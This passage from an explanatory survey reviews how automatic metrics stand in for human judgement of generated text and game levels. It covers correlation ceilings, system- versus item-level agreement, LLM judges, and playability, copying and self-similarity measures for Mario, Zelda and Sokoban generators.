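# Automatic Metrics as Stand-ins for Human Judgement of Generated Content: Validity, Originality and Variety

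## What automatic measures stand in for, and how they are tested

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of items, such as texts, pictures, game levels or molecules, to produce new ones. Its developers can find out directly whether the new items are good by asking people, for example by having players try the levels or readers score the stories. Often, though, they instead compute a number automatically and treat it as a sign of what people would have answered. Such a number is called a proxy metric.

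Researchers use automatic metrics largely because they save money and time. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, Reiter and Belz (2009) described one of their own projects, in which 2,000 smokers received either a computer-written letter urging them to quit or a control letter, and the researchers counted how many stopped smoking. The test cost £75,000 and took 20 months. Asking people for ratings is cheaper, but Reiter and Belz still needed several months to recruit 23 expert readers for a rating study. A metric, once set up, costs next to nothing for each further system, so a developer can check every small change to a model, or let a program adjust the model's settings to raise the score. A metric also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas people's ratings vary a good deal. In the rating study, one expert's scores averaged 4.17 on a scale from 0 to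 5, while the average across all the experts was 3.06.

These savings are worth having only if the number moves with the judgement it replaces.

### Validity, originality and variety

Many proxy metrics for generated content measure one of three properties. Validity is whether an output meets the formal requirements of its kind. For example, a sudoku with two solutions is invalid because it must have exactly one. Originality is how much an output differs from existing work, usually the training data. A wedding speech copied from a website has no originality, even if the guests enjoy it. Variety is how much the outputs of one generator differ from each other. A canteen that serves pasta with tomato sauce five days a week has very little variety, even if every plate is good.

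Validity and originality are properties of a single output, although judging originality requires a collection to compare it with. Variety is a property of a set, which matters for human ratings because people usually rate outputs one at a time or in pairs. A rater who sees only one output cannot tell whether the others are similar.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, give a formal argument that a judge who doesn't know what else a model writes cannot detect a lack of variety. Suppose human writers draw their sentences from a set of good ones, each equally likely, and this judge tries to tell machine sentences from human ones. The judge can only guess, whether the model draws from the whole set, as a perfect model would, or returns the same good sentence every time.

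In their experiments, one model wrote headlines for news stories, and 20 crowdworkers (people paid online for short tasks) rated how typical each headline was. The researchers then lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most likely words, from 1.0 to 0.7. A quality score based on the ratings alone rose from 0.58 to 0.92, where 1 means that machine and human headlines cannot be told apart by their ratings. A diversity score, which also drew on the probability the model gave each headline, fell from 0.95 to 0.34, a loss that the ratings alone would not have shown.

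People can rate variety if they see a whole set, but they find it hard. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers gave varied sets lower variety ratings when the responses were poor, and they struggled with sets of more than ten responses. The researchers had to ask for a separate quality rating first and then tell the workers to ignore quality when rating variety. Automatic measures of variety therefore often capture something that ordinary ratings miss, but the human ratings used to check them are not very reliable. Some recent work, such as *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026), keeps separate scores for quality and diversity.

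### The basic tools

The typical tool for testing validity is a solver, a program that searches for a way to complete a level or puzzle. It starts from the opening position, tries the available moves, then the moves that follow from those, and stops when it reaches the goal or has nothing left to try. If the solver follows the real rules, a solution proves that the level can be finished. A failed search proves that the level can't be finished only if the solver tried every possibility. If it ran out of time, the level may still be solvable. Neither result shows whether the level is fun.

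Measuring originality or variety requires a way to measure how different two items are. One such measure, edit distance, is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. The edit distance between "stone" and "stores" is two, because "n" is replaced with "r" and an "s" is added. The symbols can be letters, words or the tiles of a game level, and different edits can be given different weights. A developer can gauge originality by the distance from an output to the nearest item in the training data, and variety by the average distance between pairs of outputs.

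An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "The cat sat on the mat" contains five two-word runs, and "the cat sat on the rug" shares four of them. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, is based on the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in reference texts by human writers. A large overlap with these references raises the text's score, whereas a large overlap with the training data counts against its originality. Both uses have the same weakness, since a paraphrase with identical meaning can get a low score, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*. Self-BLEU measures the n-gram overlap between a generator's own outputs, with low overlap taken as a sign of variety. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) reports that a model that emits random words gets a perfect Self-BLEU score.

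Embeddings are an attempt to represent meaning rather than wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an item, and training places similar items close together. Two paraphrases with few words in common can therefore have similar embeddings, but so can a sentence and its negation, as Oliva and colleagues note. The distances between embeddings also depend on which network produced them.

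The newest of these tools is the LLM judge, a large language model that developers ask to rate outputs in place of a person. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gave such a model a news article, a summary and a description of the quality to rate, and asked for a digit from 1 to 5. The score was the average of the five digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. An LLM judge can in principle rate anything a prompt can describe, but its scores shift with the wording of the prompt.

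### Testing a proxy against people

To test a proxy, researchers collect people's ratings of the same items, or decisions about them, as a human reference and compute the correlation between the reference and the proxy scores. Correlations range from −1 to 1. Near 1, high proxy scores go with high ratings; near −1, they go with low ratings; near 0, neither pattern holds. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order.

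Neither version tests whether the scores are at the right level. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, imagine a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, on a scale where 7 is good enough to use, and an LLM judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, yet the worker would accept three summaries and the judge none. The same problem appears on a large scale in their data, where workers found 61.1% of AI responses to workplace tasks acceptable, while the scores of 33 LLM judge set-ups implied rates from 3.0% to 97.9%. A proxy with this fault may still be useful for ranking responses, but not for deciding which ones meet a pass mark.

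People also disagree with one another when they rate the same items. Inter-rater agreement is how closely their ratings match. A common measure of it, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes. Six people had rated how well each message captured the change, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. Taking the median or mean of the six scores hides this disagreement. He, Shan and colleagues therefore leave out one rater at a time, measure how well that person matches the median of the others, and compare the proxy's agreement with that result, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement.

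Disagreement also limits how high a correlation can go. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between items and not noise. Researchers can estimate it by having similar people rate the items twice and correlating the two sets. Random errors in the ratings do not, on average, move in step with the proxy, so they add nothing to the part of the calculation that captures shared movement. They do widen the spread of the ratings, by which the calculation then divides. The relation, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is:

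observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the proxy × reliability of the ratings)

Since the true correlation cannot exceed 1, the largest expected observed correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.49 and the proxy has no noise (a reliability of 1), the ceiling is √0.49, or 0.7. A flawless proxy would then score 0.7, and one that scored 0.35 would reach half the maximum. A reliability of 0.49 is realistic, since *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports values between 0.49 and 0.55 for single human ratings.

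Averaging more ratings per item raises the ceiling because independent errors partly cancel. If each rating has a reliability of 0.49, the mean of three has a reliability of about 0.74, and the ceiling is 0.86. The gain is larger when single ratings are noisier. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) puts the ceiling for ratings of how safe streets look in pictures at 0.37 with one rating per picture, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

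Knowing the ceiling helps to distinguish a poor metric from inconsistent ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derived a version of the ceiling for datasets in which some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others, and applied it to a program that predicts how people will rate the sound quality of speech recordings. Over all recordings, the program correlated 0.87 with the ratings, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling 0.70. The lower ceiling shows that raters were less consistent on these recordings, but the wider gap between the correlation and the ceiling shows that the program was also worse.

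The ceiling is easy to misuse. It can be far above the level of a typical person. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters of spoken fluency was so reliable that the ceiling was 0.99, but a single trained rater correlated only about 0.6 with that average. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling can also give a badly wrong estimate of the true correlation. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, a paper on psychological tests, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

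A more basic problem is that the formula counts whatever the raters have in common as signal, even if it isn't what the researcher wanted to measure. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on four qualities. For coherence, the average ratings had a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both panels looked sound. Yet averaged over the four qualities, the same LLM judge correlated 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, and the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it. The cause of the split is unknown, and the two panels had followed different procedures, with the experts seeing each other's scores before a second round. A correlation with "human judgement" is therefore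 hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were.

### Ranking generators and ranking items

A proxy can rank generators correctly and their outputs wrongly. Suppose that two generators produce three outputs each:

| Output | Proxy score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3 |
| A2 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 | 3 | 1 |
| B1 | 11 | 6 |
| B2 | 12 | 5 |
| B3 | 13 | 4 |

Generator A averages 2 on the proxy and 2 in the human ratings, and generator B averages 12 and 5. B scores higher on both, so a developer who uses the proxy to choose between the generators will choose the better one. Within each generator, however, the proxy ranks outputs in exactly the reverse order of the ratings, a correlation of −1, so a developer who used it to pick the best output of either generator would pick the worst one.

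Agreement is called system-level when it is measured on the averages of whole generators and item-level when it is measured on single outputs. Item-level agreement depends on which outputs are compared. Pooling all six rows gives a Pearson correlation of 0.79, which comes entirely from the gap between the generators. Another common method, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) distinguishes from pooling, correlates the scores of different systems' outputs for each input, then averages the correlations across inputs. If A1 and B1 answer the same prompt, and likewise the other two pairs, this method gives 1, because B scores higher than A on both measures every time. The same six rows can therefore give a correlation of −1, 0.79 or 1.

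A developer choosing between generators should look at the system-level correlation. To filter one generator's outputs, or to train it with the proxy as a reward, the developer needs the proxy to agree with human judgement across that generator's outputs, which a high system-level correlation does not guarantee. System-level correlations also tend to be calculated from few data points, because each generator supplies only one. With two generators, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, unless there is a tie.

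### Early tests on generated text

Reiter and Belz ran one of the first careful tests outside translation and summarisation, using short wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. In the second of two experiments, 14 experienced forecast readers scored texts from six computer systems and from human forecasters for clarity and accuracy. Five metrics, including BLEU and a score based on edit distance, compared the same texts with references written by three meteorologists. At the system level, the metrics' correlations with clarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, while their correlations with accuracy were all slightly negative and not significant. Among texts that conveyed the same content, the edit-distance score correlated 0.97 with clarity.

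The metrics are a proxy for readability, which matters less than accuracy. In an earlier study of the same kind of forecast, readers sometimes found one text easier to read and the other more accurate. They preferred the accurate text overall in 55% of those cases and the easier one in 18%. The correlations are also uncertain, since each is based on at most seven data points, and Reiter and Belz conceded that none would pass a strict test of significance.

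In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested 21 metrics on individual outputs. Three systems produced 2,460 descriptions of restaurants and hotels, and three crowdworkers rated each one. The highest positive correlation between any metric and the ratings was 0.33, for a count of words per sentence, which did much worse on other data. Noise among the raters explains only part of this, since the reliability of the ratings was 0.45, which by the formula above sets a ceiling of roughly 0.67. The metrics did better on bad outputs, and the correlations of the word-based ones rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for descriptions that people found uninformative.

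System-level agreement looked more promising. In all three datasets, the word-overlap metrics gave the higher score to the system that people rated more informative. But each dataset had only two systems, so a metric that picked at random would match people's ratings in all three one time in eight.

*The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) found that automatic metrics fail in similar ways, so combining several weak ones may add little. It used 270,000 scores from nine datasets covering dialogue, image description, summarisation and translation. For each pair of measures, it calculated how often they ranked two systems in opposite order, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for a complete reversal. The average distance was 0.20 between two automatic metrics, 0.16 between two kinds of human rating, such as readability and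 content, and 0.35 between a human rating and an automatic metric. Even a model trained on all the metrics at once rarely reached a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings. The human ratings may be close partly because raters' overall impressions influenced every score, but that would not explain why the metrics resemble each other.

LLM judges often do better than the older metrics in these three studies, but they still agree with each other more than with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, LLM judges correlated about 0.83 with each other and 0.65 with human raters. The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) correlated 0.53 with each other, and 0.28 and 0.34 with people. Agreement between two judges is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

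## Game levels: playability, copying and self-similarity

Game levels are a favourable case for automatic metrics because whether a player can finish one is mostly a matter of fact, unlike the coherence of a news summary, which is partly a matter of opinion. A program can often check that a level can be finished by searching for a route. Researchers who generate levels usually combine this playability check with measures of copying and repetition.

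Halina and Guzdial (2023), in *Tree-Based Reconstructive Partitioning*, chose three such metrics as "stand-ins for a human evaluation of quality". Their generator, TRP, is for developers at an early stage of a game, who may have only one finished level as an example. TRP has a search program play that level, records where the player went and died, and builds new levels around those routes from pieces of the original. They compared TRP with six older generators on Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps from left to right past pits and enemies, and a simplified version of Zelda, in which the player collects a key in a small maze and takes it to a door.

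The researchers decided against asking game designers to use TRP or rate its levels because the paper was a first look at the method and they wanted an exhaustive analysis, which they thought unsuitable for a study with people. The size of the analysis partly justifies this decision. Their tables cover nearly 2,000 levels, and the self-similarity scores required more than 80,000 pairwise comparisons. But designers could have rated a sample, and without such ratings the paper cannot show that people would have ranked the generators in the same order.

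### How the three measures work

Playability is the percentage of levels that pass an automatic check of whether they can be finished. For Mario, Halina and Guzdial used A*, a search method that tries the most promising moves first, to look for a path from the first free position in the third column to the end of the level. For Zelda, a program first checks that the level has exactly one player, at least one key and at least one door. It then does a flood fill, which starts at the player's tile and keeps marking open tiles next to marked ones until none are left. The level passes if the marked area reaches a key and a door. The fill tests only whether tiles connect, so a level could pass even if its enemies made it practically impossible to finish.

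The second measure, plagiarism, tests originality. The program lays a generated level over the source level and counts the positions where both have the same tile. A Zelda level has 13 × 9 = 117 positions, so if 90 match, the score is 77%. Self-similarity, the test of variety, is the same percentage calculated between two generated levels and averaged over all pairs (4,950 for a set of 100 levels).

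The paper calls this percentage "edit-distance", which is confusing because a higher score means more copying, whereas a larger edit distance means that two levels are less alike. A true edit distance also allows insertions and deletions, but this measure only compares tiles in the same position.

### Scores for Mario and Zelda

These rows from the paper's tables show how the measures behave. "Source" is the level or levels that the generator learned from.

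| Game and source | Generator | Playable | Copying | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, levels 1-1 and 1-2 | Autoencoder | 100% | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| Mario, levels 1-1 and 1-2 | MCMCTS | 100% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| Mario, levels 1-1 and 1-2 | TRP, varied settings | 88% | 72.9% | 71.4% |
| Mario, level 1-1 | Sturgeon | 3% | 88.2% | 90.1% |
| Mario, level 1-2 | Sturgeon | 51% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
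| Mario, level 1-2 | TRP, varied settings | 90% | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Zelda, level 2 | Wave Function Collapse | 0% | 45.0% | 48.1% |
| Zelda, level 2 | TRP, fixed settings | 96% | 88.3% | 95.3% |

All the Mario levels from two of the older generators were playable, but this overstates how good the levels were. The autoencoder, a neural network that compresses pieces of a level and rebuilds them with some noise, produced largely empty levels. MCMCTS, which builds levels one column at a time, only rearranged the columns of level 1-2 until the new level was long enough.

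The copying scores wrongly rated nearly empty levels as worse plagiarism (87.8%) than levels made entirely of copied columns (81.2%), probably because of empty space. If 80% of a source level is sky, a completely blank level matches it at 80% of positions without copying anything a designer put there. Even two unrelated levels that each scatter 80% sky at random will match on sky alone at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of positions. A copying score therefore means little without knowing roughly how high unrelated levels would score in the same game.

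In Zelda, Wave Function Collapse, which fills a grid so that each small patch resembles a patch of the example, had the lowest copying scores, with 45.0% on one source level and 45.8% on the other. None of its levels were playable, mainly because a method that matches only small patches cannot ensure that the whole level contains one player, a key and a door with a path between them.

### Reading the measures together

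Halina and Guzdial anticipated this last problem and advise readers to consider all three measures together, because random noise would score low on copying and self-similarity but still be useless to a designer.

Suppose a game has ten types of tile and a program fills every position at random, with each type equally likely. Each tile has a 1/10 chance of matching the source level's tile at the same position, so the copying score is about 10%. Two random levels also match at about 10% of positions, because the chance that both have a particular type is 1/100 and there are ten types. By these two measures, the random levels would be more original and more varied than those of any generator in the study. But hardly any could be finished, so they would score poorly on playability.

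The advice doesn't help with a shifted copy. If a row of tiles alternates between ground and gap, a copy shifted one column to the right matches the original at 0% of positions. The copy appears completely new, though it is just as playable. A true edit distance would reveal the copying, because inserting one tile at the front and deleting one at the end turns the original into the copy, however long the rows are. Real levels contain long stretches of sky and ground that still match after a shift, so a shift would lower their match scores by less.

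In *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning*, Halina and Guzdial (2026) tested PRP, a successor to TRP, on a small game of their own in which a skeleton walks dogs to bones. Given a single example level, PRP reproduced the arrangement of the dogs exactly but moved it to another part of the grid. A comparison by position would count the moved dogs as new.

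In the 2023 paper, Sturgeon, which builds levels to satisfy rules learned from the example, and a simpler method, a Markov chain, often copied less than TRP. Halina and Guzdial attribute this to noise, since most of these generators' levels were unplayable. That explanation holds for Wave Function Collapse in Zelda, where no levels were playable and a low copying score is therefore worthless. But unplayable levels don't always have low copying scores. Sturgeon's levels based on level 1-1 matched the source at 88.2% of positions, though only 3% of them were playable.

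The explanation also fails for Sturgeon on level 1-2, where 51% of its levels were playable. Its average copying score was 68.5%, against 78.4% and 79.6% for the two versions of TRP. If unplayable levels had lowered Sturgeon's average substantially, its playable levels would have to score well above 68.5%, but the scores are too close together for that. The paper reports a spread of ±2.1 points, which must be a standard deviation rather than a standard error, because the same column includes a value of ±8.3 and the standard error for 100 percentages cannot be much above 5. With a standard deviation of 2.1, the average for the playable 51% can exceed the overall average by at most 2.1 × √(0.49/0.51), or about 2.1 points. Their average is therefore at most about 70.5%, still about eight points below TRP. Sturgeon's playable levels were less copied, though a developer might well prefer TRP here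 because far more of its levels work.

Leaving the unplayable levels out of the other averages would be simpler. Beukman, Cleghorn and James (2022) did this in *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search* when they compared the variety and difficulty of levels from several generators.

### Counting levels that pass every test

Another solution is to count only the levels that are playable, new and different from each other all at once. Todd, Earle and colleagues (2023) did this in *Level Generation Through Large Language Models* for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. They trained the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write levels as text. Those models are now long out of date, but the measures are still useful.

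A level counted as playable if it was a rectangle of valid characters with one player and equal numbers of boxes and targets, and if an A* search solved it. It counted as novel if its edit distance from every training level was above five. Todd and colleagues measured diversity as the size of the largest set of generated levels that are all at least five edits apart, divided by the number of levels generated. For example, if 60 of 100 generated levels are near-copies of one another and the other 40 are all different, the largest set contains the 40 and one of the 60, so the diversity is 0.41. Finding the largest set can take impractically long, so the program stops after a million iterations and reports the largest set it has found, which means the true diversity may be higher.

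Their overall score applies the diversity measure to the levels that are both novel and playable, again as a share of all levels generated. When GPT-2 was trained on 282 levels by a human designer, 59% of its output was novel and 30% was playable, and the diversity was 0.83. If novelty and playability had been unrelated, about 18% of the levels would have been both novel and playable. But the overall score was only 0.02, because the playable levels were mostly copies. When GPT-2 was trained on 438,000 computer-made levels, 97% of its output was novel and 54% was playable, and the overall score was 0.53, about what the separate figures would suggest. Separate averages can therefore be badly misleading for one model even when they are accurate for another.

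Nasir and Togelius (2023), in *Practical PCG Through Large Language Models*, also measured the share of generated levels that were both playable and novel, using rooms for a game still in development. To count, a room had to meet the game's layout rules and differ from every room in the training data in at least 10% of its tiles. The program then swapped the room's decorative floor patterns, such as wood and marble, and repeated the comparison, so that an old room with a new floor would not count as original. Starting from 60 rooms made by the developers, they reached 37%.

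Papers define these metrics so differently that their scores are rarely comparable, even when the metrics share a name. *Improving Conditional Level Generation using Automated Validation in Match-3 Games* (2024) defines its plagiarism score as the percentage of generated levels identical to a training level. A generator that changed one tile in each level it copied would score 0% on this metric, but close to 100% on the one Halina and Guzdial used.

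Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues (2025) tried to standardise such tests in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, which covers 12 problems, including Mario, Sokoban and Zelda levels. For each problem, the benchmark separately reports the percentage of outputs that pass a set of quality criteria and the percentage that differ enough from the rest. This separation matters because varied outputs can still be poor. On three of the problems, a random generator produced more unique outputs than two evolutionary methods, even when those methods were rewarded for diversity. But across all problems and settings, only 32 of its 360 runs ended with at least one output of acceptable quality, compared with 224 for the better evolutionary method.

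### When the solver fails

A playability score also depends on the search program. Todd and colleagues gave A* 150,000 steps per Sokoban level and counted a level as unplayable if A* found no solution within that limit, so their playability figures are lower bounds. In their 2026 paper, Halina and Guzdial worked mostly with seven-by-seven Sokoban grids, which are small enough for a program to check every reachable position and determine whether a level can be solved.

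Mario is harder to search because the character moves smoothly and the enemies also move. Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022), in *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, ran a well-known A* agent on ten of the original Mario levels, and it failed to finish some of them. The agent heads for the right-hand edge of the screen, and some levels have barriers that force the player to turn back. The usual automatic test would count these levels as unplayable, even though millions of people have played them. The agent can also behave differently on the same level from one run to the next. In their other 2022 paper, Beukman and colleagues therefore ran it five times per level and counted a level as playable if the agent finished it once.

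A generator that has to satisfy such an agent will tend to avoid levels that require backtracking, even if players would enjoy them. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their benchmark. They note that A* stands in for human players in its Mario test, and that a perfect score would not mean a generator is the best one for Mario.

### Comparing how levels play

Another weakness of tile matching is that a single tile can decide whether a level works. In *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) generated 100 levels for each of four simple games and replaced single tiles at random. This changed whether the level could be solved in 78.9% of cases for a game like Sokoban, 43.1% for a cave maze and 17.1% for a platform game like Mario. Two levels can therefore match at 99% of positions even though only one can be solved. Todd and colleagues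 acknowledge the same problem with their edit distance, since changing one tile can give a level a very different solution.

Beukman and colleagues instead compare the actions the A* agent takes to solve each level, written as a sequence such as right, right, down, right. The difference between two levels is the edit distance between their sequences, divided by the length of the longer one. It is 0 when the sequences are identical and can be as high as 1.

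To show the advantage of their agent-based measure, Beukman and colleagues made a set of mazes with one fixed path from start to finish and random tiles in the parts that the player cannot reach. An older measure, based on how much space a computer saves by compressing two levels together, rated most pairs as very different. The agent-based measure gave every pair a 0. This seems right for these mazes, but the measure would also give a 0 to two mazes with the same shortest route and different dead ends, which a person trying to find the way would experience as different. Another possible fault is that different actions can have nearly the same effect, as when Mario jumps to the right instead of running. Beukman and colleagues checked this by comparing the agent's positions instead of its actions, and the two versions correlated above 0.7. They left comparison with human judgements of variety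 for later work.

Unsolvable levels distort this measure too, and can raise or lower it depending on the game. In their neuroevolution experiments, Beukman and colleagues scored only solvable levels, except for a generator that placed tiles at random, which made too few solvable levels. In Mario, 8% of the random levels were solvable, and the random generator had the highest agent-based variety, at 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the best of the other generators. In mazes, where only 0.2% of the random levels were solvable, it scored 0.00. The agent probably has no route to record in a blocked maze, while in Mario it can run and jump for a while before it gets stuck.

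Playable levels can also vary in their tiles without varying much in how they play, or the reverse, so a developer who measures one kind of variety cannot assume the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding Horizons of Level Diversity via Multi-objective Evolutionary Learning*, trained Mario generators to make playable levels. They also rewarded some generators for differences in the small patterns of tiles that make up each level, some for differences in the routes an agent took, and some for both. In the training runs they illustrate, generators rewarded only for varied routes made levels that looked alike, and generators rewarded only for varied patterns led the agent along similar routes. Generators rewarded for both achieved a better balance.

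### Human-made levels as a yardstick

Random tiles vary a lot, yet most of these papers treat more variety as better. In 2026, Halina and Guzdial provided a point of comparison by scoring human-made Sokoban levels with the same measures as the generated ones. Tile diversity in this table is the average percentage of positions at which two levels differ, so a higher value means less self-similarity. The last two columns give the numbers of distinct solutions and distinct "signatures" in the whole set, each divided by the number of levels. A signature records only the directions in which the player pushes the boxes, and treats rotated or mirrored solutions as the same.

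| Levels | Playable | Duplicates | Tile diversity | Solutions per level | Signatures per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 100% | 0% | 36.8% | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| PRP | 100% | 0% | 50.9% | 1.92 | 0.53 |
| PCGRL (Turtle) | 86.4% | 0% | 53.0% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Sturgeon-MKIII | 100% | 1.2% | 29.4% | 2.14 | 0.12 |
| Path of Destruction | 100% | 72.0% | 15.5% | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Playability alone would not distinguish PRP from Path of Destruction, a generator that produced duplicates 72% of the time. Tile diversity does distinguish them, but PRP and PCGRL both score well above the human levels on it, and Halina and Guzdial caution that a high value may indicate noise. Human designers tend to repeat certain features, such as a wall around the edge, which lowers tile diversity without making the puzzles less varied.

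The pattern varies between games. In *Bootstrapping Conditional GANs for Video Game Level Generation* (2019), human-made Zelda levels differed from each other by a mean of 33.3 tiles, compared with 24.3 and 19.1 for levels from two generators. A score that is suspiciously high in Sokoban might be too low in Zelda, which is hard to know without human levels for comparison.

The counts of solutions and signatures measure something closer to what a player does. Sturgeon-MKIII's levels have slightly more solutions each than the human-designed levels but only about an eighth as many signatures, so many of the solutions evidently differ in how the player walks and not in how the boxes move. Its grids were also eight by eight, which leaves more room for different walks.

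The human lead in signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only 12 human levels and at least 1,000 from each generator. Repeats become more common as a set grows. A generator that could produce only 100 different signatures might still score close to 1 on a set of 12 levels, but it could never score above 0.1 on a set of 1,000. A fair comparison would draw sets of 12 from each generator. Tile diversity does not have this problem, since it is an average over pairs and does not systematically rise or fall with set size.

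Unlike the 2023 study, the 2026 comparison does not measure copying from the 12 human-made source levels. The originality of PRP's levels therefore remains untested, even though PRP assembles them from parts of those source levels.

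## Game levels: whether the measures agree with players

*On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) surveys 86 papers from roughly five years, each of which introduced a new level generator. In 37 of them the evaluation included features calculated directly from the level, and in 27 it included human play, with some papers using both. Fitness scores, which are formulas for overall quality, appeared in 33. Only 8 papers used a questionnaire that earlier research had validated, and only 11 compared the new generator with one from previous research.

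Withington and colleagues counted every evaluation with human players, however small or flawed, so the 27 papers that included one may not all be sound. They also warn that a fitness score can mislead, since one formula is unlikely to capture everything that makes a level good. Only a handful of studies have checked such formulas against people's ratings of the same levels.

### Four common metrics and 37 players

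Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015) ran the first systematic test in *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, using a variant of Super Mario Bros. They examined four metrics, each scaled from 0 to 1.

Linearity is how closely a level follows a straight line. A program fits a line through the centres of the platforms and hills and averages their distances from it. Smaller distances give a higher score. Density is the average number of hills stacked at each horizontal position.

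Leniency is meant to measure how easy a level is. Each power-up (an item that makes Mario stronger) adds 1, each cannon, flower tube or gap subtracts 0.5, and each enemy subtracts 1. The program then subtracts the average width of the gaps. Before scaling, a level with two power-ups, four enemies and two gaps averaging three tiles wide would score 2 − 4 − 1 − 3 = −6.

Compression distance measures variety. The program writes each level as a sequence of numbers that record changes in height, enemies and items, and the edges of gaps. It then compresses the sequences for two levels separately and together. If compressing them together saves a lot of space, the levels have much in common and the distance is small. A generator's score is the average distance between pairs of its levels.

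In the experiment, 37 people each played a practice level and then one level from each of four generators. The Notch generator places enemies and obstacles at random, in numbers that depend on a difficulty setting. The two HCTA generators join short Notch levels whose difficulty people have already rated. One arranges them so that the difficulty rises to a peak and then falls, and the other varies the difficulty at random. ORE makes levels with a quite different structure. After each level, the players rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that it was enjoyable, good-looking and difficult. A rating of 1 meant strong agreement, so lower numbers in the last three columns mean more enjoyable, better-looking or harder levels.

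| Generator | Leniency | Linearity | Density | Compression distance | Enjoyable | Good-looking | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCTA, rise and fall | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 2.24 | 2.32 | 3.46 |
| HCTA, random | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2.70 | 2.38 | 3.38 |
| ORE | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.27 |
| Notch | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 2.62 | 2.92 | 3.84 |

The two HCTA generators have almost identical scores on all four metrics, but players got significantly more enjoyment from the levels that rise and fall in difficulty. The metrics' definitions explain this mismatch. Leniency adds up a level's objects regardless of position, and linearity and density measure only the terrain, so none of the three depends on the order of the challenges. Compression distance does depend on the order, but it only compares a generator's levels with each other, so it cannot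 show whether the order is good.

Leniency was wrong in the opposite way. The HCTA levels were much harder than the others according to this metric, but players' difficulty ratings did not differ significantly between generators. Players rated ORE's levels hardest on average, although the metric classed them as lenient.

Linearity and density correctly indicated that the ORE and Notch levels look different from the HCTA levels, but not which levels look better. On average, players preferred the look of the HCTA levels, which have intermediate linearity, to that of both the straightest and the most uneven levels. A developer who raised or lowered linearity could therefore make levels look worse.

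Across individual levels, the Spearman correlation was 0.199 between leniency and rated difficulty and 0.18 between linearity and rated visual appeal, while no metric correlated with enjoyment. The design of the experiment probably lowered these figures. Only one person rated each level, which made the ratings noisy, and the researchers had set the generators to difficulty they judged similar, which left little variation for leniency to measure. But noise does not explain the enjoyment result well, because the same ratings were consistent enough to separate the generators. Mariño and colleagues recommend the metrics for early exploration and for checking variety, but not as a replacement for player studies.

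### Counting enemies

Mariño and Lelis then joined a larger study, *Understanding Mario* (Summerville et al., 2017), which had a more hopeful result. It used 2,715 ratings of 1,437 short levels, each about a tenth of the normal length and all from the Notch generator at various difficulty settings. The researchers tested 89 metrics, 85 of them new, including the number and position of each type of tile, the number of jumps needed to finish, and the share of objects that the player cannot reach.

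They also estimated how consistent people's ratings are. Two volunteers had rated the same 453 levels, and one of them had rated 38 levels twice. The last column of this table applies the ceiling formula from the first section to the agreement between the two volunteers.

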